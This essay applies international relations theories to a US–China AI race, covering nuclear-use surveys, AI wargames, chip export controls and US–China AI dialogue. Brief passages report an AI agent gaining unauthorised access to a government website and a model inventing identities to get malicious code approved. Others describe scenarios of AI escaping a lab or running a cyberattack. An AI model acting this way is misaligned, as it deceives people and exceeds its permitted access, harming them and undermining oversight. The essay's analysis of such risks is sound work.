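Tannenwald found evidence of a nuclear taboo in what American leaders said to one another. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether the American public shared it. Their respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a hidden laboratory and chose between a conventional strike and a nuclear one. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Those who objected to the nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. The odds of success should have mattered much less if respondents found nuclear use unthinkable.

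In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to recreate President Truman's choice in 1945. Americans surveyed in July 2015 read that Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, at a cost of about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Sixty per cent would have approved of a strike that killed 2 million civilians, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

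That figure measures approval of a president's decision, and fewer people would have chosen the strike themselves. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (The National Interest, 2017) reports that 55.6 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to an invasion, while 67 per cent preferred a conventional bombing with the same death toll. The gap of about 11 points suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, but little to killing civilians. Another group could also choose a diplomatic settlement, and 41.1 per cent did, according to Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017). Some people therefore supported the bomb only because they had no peaceful option.

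A later experiment with the same kind of scenario varied the number of American soldiers at risk. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports the answers of 2,957 Americans recruited in 2024 through a paid-survey website. When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When continuing the ground war would kill 40,000 American soldiers, 50 per cent preferred the strike. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million Iranians rose less, from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Each figure comes from only about 200 people, so it could be off by several percentage points, but the upward trend is clear.

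The researchers then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war.

| Strike people saw first | Chose it at first | Chose the 100,000-death strike from all three options | Chose the 2-million-death strike from all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 32% | 28% | 4% |
| 2 million deaths | 28% | 35% | 5% |

Among people who had first considered killing 2 million, total support for nuclear use rose from 28 to 40 per cent, because a strike that killed 100,000 looked moderate by comparison. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Advisers who draw up a leader's options could have the same effect, even unintentionally. In a confrontation over AI, for example, a cyberattack on a rival's data centres might seem mild next to a missile strike on them, although either could start a war.

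Personality also mattered. People with harsh views on issues such as the death penalty and immigration were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those with the mildest views. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats, but this difference disappeared among the most punitive members of each party. Theorists in all three schools give little attention to the temperament of individual leaders, who might differ just as widely over an AI race.

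Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. *Kettles of Hawks*, by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, reports a similar experiment in four countries. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and Britons the least, with Americans and the French in between. In all four countries, support rose when nuclear weapons worked better than conventional ones and fell as more civilians would die. In experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible for it. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New publication*, Russians' support for nuclear use stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite their government's nuclear threats.

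However, about 70 per cent of all the choices in the 2024 experiment were against nuclear use. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) describes research in which vivid information about what a nuclear attack does to people reduced Americans' support for nuclear use. In an experiment with 2,350 Americans and Britons, people rightly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive than chemical ones but were more averse to chemical attacks. The stigma against chemical weapons probably explains this, since destructiveness can't. The result also shows that a stigma need not attach to the most dangerous technology.

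### Do taboos bind leaders instead?

Constructivists can reply that these surveys asked the wrong people. Reid Pauly points out in the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. People closer to the decision seem more cautious. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, gave parallel experiments to the American public and to experts (military officers and strategists), and found the experts significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the experts.

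But caution may have little to do with morality. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 wargames that the US government held between 1958 and 1972, often with senior officials as players. In *Article Review 120*, Ludvik (2019) counts the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. They mentioned retaliation or escalation in twelve games, military usefulness in nine and reputation in eight, but ethics in only two or three. The designers of one game tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still saw no way that using them would deter further attacks. Ludvik finds about a quarter of the classifications debatable, but not enough to change the finding that players seldom raised ethics.

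The eight games in which players worried about reputation support constructivism more than they first appear to. Using a nuclear weapon damages a country's reputation only if other countries think it wrong, so the norm can restrain even a leader who doesn't share it. Norms may also affect which options reach a leader. Surveys present respondents with a nuclear option, whereas in government somebody has to propose it, and colleagues may object. Washington Monthly notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff in Sagan and Valentino's story offered no opinion, while real foreign policy experts would probably speak out. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, accept that the survey evidence is impressive but call the literature "theoretically problematic" as a guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons.

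However, public opinion can influence leaders. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British members of parliament and on American and British government employees. When they read that the public favoured a nuclear strike after an Iranian chemical attack, they were significantly more likely to support one themselves. In a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public opinion swayed the British government employees but had no clear effect on the American employees or the members of parliament.

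Together, the experiments weaken the claim that most people regard nuclear use as unthinkable. They are weaker evidence against the claim that norms work through institutions and reputation. A norm against building superintelligence would probably have to work this way too, through professional rules, export controls and fear of condemnation, because public revulsion might not last through a crisis in which building it seemed to offer safety.

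### What people say about superintelligence

The best-known poll on halting superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also published the Statement on Superintelligence. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation.

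Roussel and colleagues take this as one of several signs that fear of losing control is growing, which in their model makes a pause more attractive. They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates it. But that poll dates from May 2023, when 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. In a YouGov poll from the same year, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Because these polls used different questions, they show that worry is widespread but not that it is rising.

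In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but by 2015 only 46 per cent called them the right thing to do. The fall suggests a growing norm against using the bomb, but most Americans still approved of using it when Sagan and Valentino gave them a choice like Truman's that same year. The 64 per cent who say that superintelligence should wait until it is safe have not had to choose between waiting and letting China build it first, so the figure may overstate how many would still support waiting if they faced that choice.

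Other answers suggest this choice would divide them. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in spring 2025. About four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a president could cite the poll to support either a treaty or a race.

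Chinese evidence is thinner and harder to compare. In April 2023 a Beijing research centre led by the AI scientist Yi Zeng surveyed a non-representative sample of 566 people in China about the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. About 27 per cent supported the pause, while about 91 per cent wanted an ethics and safety framework for large models that serve the public. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese public may therefore want safety rules but feel less need to stop AI development. Public opinion also has less influence on policy in China, and some respondents may say what they think the government wants to hear.

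### National race or common danger?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. The survey was an early test of the constructivist claim that descriptions of AI affect which policies people support. Before answering questions about policy towards China, some respondents read short messages about national competition, the dangers of an arms race or the common interests of humanity. The messages had little effect on their answers. Many respondents wanted the United States both to invest more in military AI and to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, and saw no contradiction between the two.

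This is weak evidence against securitisation theory, because a few sentences in a questionnaire carry much less authority than a president's warnings. The survey also took place four years before the release of ChatGPT, when superintelligence seemed much more remote. But newer research on nuclear weapons also finds that messages have limited effects. In work described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino gave people arguments about nuclear use and then counterarguments, which largely cancelled the effects of most messages. Only the warning that American nuclear use could set a precedent for attacks on America or its allies still reduced support for nuclear use after the counterarguments.

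Campaigners for restraint on AI might learn from that exception. An appeal to the interests of all humanity may lose its effect once people hear about the threat from China. A warning that a reckless American project would encourage a reckless Chinese one appeals to national self-interest, and its effect might last longer. In a stronger test, researchers would tell one group that superintelligence could let China dominate the world and another that nobody might be able to control it. They would then give each group the opposing argument and ask whether the United States should stop if China stopped, and whether it should stop if China did not.

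There is little evidence about what officials and international relations scholars think of superintelligence, although the experiments on nuclear weapons show that officials will answer questions of this kind. Much more is known about the views of AI researchers. In a late 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These researchers know more than most people about the technology, but not about how Beijing or Washington would respond to it.

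### Playing out an AI race

War on the Rocks distinguishes wargames meant to train their players from those meant to answer a question. Intelligence Rising, the longest-running wargame about advanced AI, does some of both. Players act as governments and technology companies, mainly American and Chinese, and decide over several turns what to research, regulate and do in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years.

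Competition between the teams often made the situation less stable. Many games produced international agreements, but these tended to be fragile. Cybersecurity repeatedly affected the outcome, since a lead was worth less if a rival could steal it. Unexpected crises could also abruptly change the direction of AI development. Good endings almost always required coordination between players who started with strong reasons to compete.

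This fits the institutionalist view that rivals can reach agreements but have more trouble keeping them. But the study reports recurring patterns without counting them, so it can't show how often players raced, cooperated or attacked. The designers also made it a rule of the game that AI could become immensely powerful and that players could lose control of it. Because players who took those dangers seriously were following the rules, their behavior is not evidence that real governments would take the dangers seriously.

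In each of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as the American president's senior advisers during a single crisis. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, AI agents carry out a huge cyberattack on the United States, and the players must respond before they know who or what is behind it. The right response depends on the attacker, because a foreign government can be deterred and a criminal group can be arrested, but an AI system that nobody controls can only be contained or shut down. The exercise suggests that a government might mistake a loss of control over AI for an attack by its rival and retaliate against a country that could have helped, a danger that most models of an AI race leave out.

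In wargames about hacking into nuclear command systems, uncertainty about whether an enemy had penetrated their systems gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who trusted their own hacking tools attacked the enemy's forces more aggressively. Players who feared being hacked were more willing to hand launch authority to subordinates or to machines. These results partly contradict Kreps's view that uncertainty about a rival is the greatest danger, and the willingness to delegate to machines supports the worry of Rendall and colleagues that competition will speed up nuclear automation.

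The choice of players also affects the results. Pauly found that officials were much more cautious than the Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s, so an AI exercise with students or technology enthusiasts may exaggerate how willing governments are to take risks. A small number of games can also miss rare choices. If players made a particular choice in one game out of twenty on average, there would be an 11 per cent chance of never seeing it in 43 games. More games would help, but not if they all shared the same mistaken assumptions about how AI develops.

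There is some reason to take wargames seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who had recently played in games designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling, said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". But players in the 1960s already knew what nuclear weapons could do, whereas nobody playing a game about superintelligence knows what it could do or has anything to lose. The public surveys have the same weakness. The 2015 and 2024 experiments both asked about an imaginary war with Iran, before the United States and Israel began a real one in February 2026 (Institute for Global Affairs, *How Americans View the Iran War*). People who have lived through the real war might answer differently, and a president facing the choice might differ from both groups.

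## What states have done about AI so far

Governments that restrict chip exports and hold summits have more at stake than players in a wargame, so their conduct is a better test of the three schools. Offensive realists would expect the United States to hold China back as much as it could, and China to sacrifice almost anything to catch up. Defensive realists would expect each side's precautions to alarm the other, but both sides to try to avoid a war. Liberal institutionalists would look for arrangements that let the two governments share information about common dangers. Constructivists would expect policy to follow from how leaders describe AI and each other.

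### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are the main American tool for slowing Chinese AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). The administration also restricted Americans from helping some Chinese chip factories. The policy has since changed direction several times.

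| Date | American decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Ban Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Allow the H20 again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Consider sales of the H200, a much faster chip, case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirm that the licence rules cover Chinese companies' branches abroad | Tighter |
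| November 2026 | Restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

The United States now lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Butler's *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026). The US government takes 25 per cent of the sales, and China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Nvidia's most advanced chips remain banned.

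An offensive realist can easily explain the 2022 controls, but not why the United States later let its main rival buy better chips. One possible reason is that China would be easier to control if it relied on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the H20 decision as an attempt to return to the American policy from before October 2022, and says China is unlikely to accept the dependence this requires. Lobbying is a simpler explanation, since Nvidia's chief executive had spent months asking for the change.

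China's response fits realism better. A day after Washington approved the H200, Chinese customs officials reportedly said they would not let the chips in, and other officials urged companies not to buy them (DirectIndustry's *The Chip Stalemate* (2026) cites Reuters and Nikkei Asia). Butler reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock. The government seems to have overruled companies that wanted the chips. Waltz's theory predicts this because it holds that states worry about depending on a rival even when trade would make them richer.

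The controls on chip exports also have gaps. A May 2025 decision not to enforce some of Biden's last rules left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign branches needed licences. Guidance issued a year later confirmed that they did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* calls this part of a pattern of "leakage and patching" and says that data centres already using the chips could keep them.

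The November 2026 rule addresses another gap, which let Chinese companies rent American chips in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify who is using their chips, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

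Tang also reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, linking security policy to a trade truce may have weakened enforcement, whereas Keohane described how linking issues can support an agreement.

These records of who uses which chips matter for premise 3, that states can verify limits without exposing secrets, because inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would need similar records. The United States is collecting them to compete, but they could later support an agreement. The Megaspeed case suggests that any register of chips would start with gaps.

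### What "dominance" means

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover. The plan's first line describes a race for "global dominance". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

But American officials have meant different things by winning the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT's release, important members of the Biden administration worried that AGI was close and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology. Selling chips to China makes some sense if the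 goal is market share, but very little if the goal is a decisive advantage. Official talk of dominance is therefore weak evidence that the American government accepts premise 1, that a lead in AI would be decisive.

The US government has also taken more control over American AI companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing system. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited a model's release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

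Realists would expect a state to take charge of a technology it considers vital to its power. Institutionalists can point out that a government must be able to restrain its own companies before it can promise other governments that it will. But the framework does not yet reassure anyone abroad. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

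### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the story of an AI race between the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) and, with Lu, Snell and Hashim, in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). The researchers traced how American technology companies, investors and think tanks have used the story since 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. A Transformer article by one of his co-authors presents much of the 2026 paper's evidence. It covers these groups' advertisements, testimony, lobbying, funding and links to government, and compares their claims with Chinese policy documents.

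It finds that companies used the supposed race to ask for many things. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for looser copyright rules. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI also promoted the story of a race with China, partly because they feared what would happen if China built AGI first.

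This kind of history can show who told the story and what they wanted, but it shows less clearly how much the story changed policy. The first broad chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, and officials who cared only about China's ordinary military power might have introduced them too. Yujia He and Richard Heeks also conclude that securitisation largely shaped the idea of an "AI cold war". They describe criticism that this idea exaggerates China's capabilities and benefits technology and defence companies.

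China's plans and spending are the main evidence that it is not racing. Its AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one large project. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In an earlier article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that the real race was among American companies.

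However, China said in its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Spending is a poor measure of how close a country is to the frontier, since Chinese companies have built competitive models with much less money. A country could also run a secret programme that its published plans don't mention, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

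The most serious objection is that China may be holding back because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, export controls may be partly why China is not racing, and its priorities could change as its own chips improve. Some critics of the race story conclude more than the evidence supports. There is no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence, but this doesn't show that China would decline to build it if it could.

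American talk of an AI race could also help cause one. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but both defensive realists and constructivists would expect this effect.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Several technology executives then called for stricter regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed these calls at first. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China,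 while Chinese officials and media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. Each side treated a warning about a shared danger as a trick by the other, much as Nathan Sears's theory of rival great powers would predict.

Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless reached two agreements on AI in Washington later that month. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council described the same arrangements in almost the same words, but called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence"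 to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments are discussing machines far more capable than people.

Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to set up an AI safety channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel might help with the danger in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which a government could mistake the actions of an AI system that nobody controls for an attack by its rival.

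Neither government has said what counts as an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities to persuade people to approve malicious code. It is unclear whether either episode would lead to a call. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what the two sides would have to tell each other. A government that had lost control of a secret project would have strong reasons not to report it.

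The United States has set limits on how far its talks with China can go. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump has said he is reluctant to add safeguards that might make the United States lose its lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed American account of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that the two countries should have "no illusions"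 about their differences.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, by the Xinhua news agency, is vaguer. It says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement (reproduced in Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Without a published text, it is hard to know what, if anything, China promised.

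The two leaders also disagreed in public about global rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed such rules at the summit. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the dispute over chips. The remote-access rule had come out days before the summit.

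Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Institutionalists can find this encouraging, because expecting to meet again gives each leader a reason to keep his promises. Realists can point out that observers are already comparing the two sides' gains. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts think Trump has gained little from the year's three summits while Xi has strengthened his international position.

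Neither government has yet promised to slow its AI development, limit a training run or admit inspectors. The agreements so far are shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues use for treaties, because they require little that each side would not have done anyway. They could still be useful. States had hotlines before they had nuclear inspections, and officials who already know one another can negotiate faster after an accident.

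### Safety institutes and the United Nations

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes after an international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. In November 2024 these institutes joined others from countries including Japan, Kenya and Singapore in a network that has since tested models together. Liberal institutionalists recommend this kind of cooperation, but China is not in the network, so it mostly builds trust between countries that were already friendly. China launched its own AI safety association in February 2025 and said it wanted international cooperation. The United States has placed a leading Chinese research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist, according to The Wire China.

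The United Nations includes both the United States and China but has less technical expertise. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI governance. The panel is supposed to summarise evidence without telling governments what to do, and it does not cover military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members despite American objections. The panel could become an epistemic community of the kind Haas studied, but only if the most powerful governments listen to it.

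International statements about AI may also discourage restraint. Natorski finds that UN and other multilateral documents tend to present AI as revolutionary and inevitable, with benefits and risks that governments must balance. The Bletchley Declaration, for instance, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but also described enormous opportunities. Constructivists would worry that if governments keep agreeing that a technology is inevitable, a proposal not to build some forms of it will sound unrealistic.

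### Norms on human control

The clearest norm so far concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them. Other nuclear powers have given similar assurances, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep them. The promise is also easy to make, because few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, the United States and China have extended the principle to all major military operations. That would matter more, because armed forces have a stronger incentive to automate conventional combat.

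On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. Two of the states that matter most to the success of this emerging norm are among the most reluctant. The United States wanted a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

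Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, November 2026).

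This is some of the best evidence for premise 2, that governments believe losing control of AI would ruin the winner too. The essay presented the danger as a threat to humanity, not only to China. But an essay in a party journal is not a decision by the party's leaders, and China gains diplomatically from looking more responsible than a United States that rejects global rules. A government that fears an intelligence explosion might also decide that it can't let a rival cause one first. Better evidence would be a step that required a real sacrifice, such as an offer to let foreigners monitor China's largest training runs.

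### How large is the lead?

Current measurements of AI models give a rough idea of how far ahead the United States is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models that companies sell access to. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one was about six months behind. In October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

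These gaps are small, which is evidence against the United States already having a commanding lead. They also weaken Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work, since three months may not be long enough to solve a hard problem. But they only compare released models. American companies may have much better unreleased ones, and some Chinese companies also keep their best models private. Test scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run, how well its army uses it, or whether its developers could have made the same advances without following others.

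The gaps also do not settle premise 1, because the value of a three-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, a country three months behind has about 60 per cent of the leader's capability. If AI began to do most AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same delay would leave the follower with an eighth of the leader's capability. Even then, the leader would have to turn its advantage into something that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival.

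### How much time is left?

Forecasters disagree about whether progress will become that fast. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project says AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

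Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect slower effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how long people and organisations need to adapt than on how capable AI is. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on more open-ended tasks. Their argument about adaptation resembles Fearon's point that states need time to turn a new weapon design into a working force.

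Whether there is time for institutions or norms to form (premise 5) depends heavily on which view is right. The Geneva experts are due to finish their text in late 2028, and governments would then need to adopt it. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could already be better than any human researcher by then. In that case, governments would have to rely mostly on what they can set up within a year or so, such as the incident channel and better records of chips. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments would have longer to build institutions and make societies more resilient.

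However, people could lose control of an AI system quickly even if AI changes society slowly. Hospitals and armies may take years to adopt a new system, but a dangerous one could escape from the laboratory that built it before anyone else had used it. Governments that expect slow change therefore still have a reason to monitor the largest AI projects now.

### Predictions and events

More than one school can explain several of these events. Defensive realists can explain the incident channel as a way to avoid an accidental war, institutionalists as a way to share information, and constructivists as a result of growing agreement that humans must control AI. The chip controls could reflect fear of Chinese power or the influence of the story that AI is a race. China's reluctance to buy the H200 is more informative, because a government interested only in its absolute gains would probably have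 let its companies buy the faster chips.

| School | Prediction | Events that fit | Events that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, offensive branch | The leader holds its rival back, and the rival tries to catch up at any cost | The chip controls of 2022 and the remote-access rule of 2026 | American sales of the H20 and H200, and no public sign of a Chinese crash programme for superintelligence |
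| Realism, defensive branch | Each side's precautions alarm the other, but both try to avoid war | China's efforts to replace American chips, and the incident channel | Neither side has offered to slow down if the other does |
| Liberal institutionalism | Rivals share information about common dangers and build on repeated dealings | The dialogue, three summits in a year and plans to exchange testing methods | No inspections or penalties, no definition of an incident, and American opposition to global rules |
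| Constructivism | Policy follows the way leaders describe AI and each other | Talks on AI risks as both governments spoke of keeping AI under human control | Tighter chip controls in the same week as a friendly summit |
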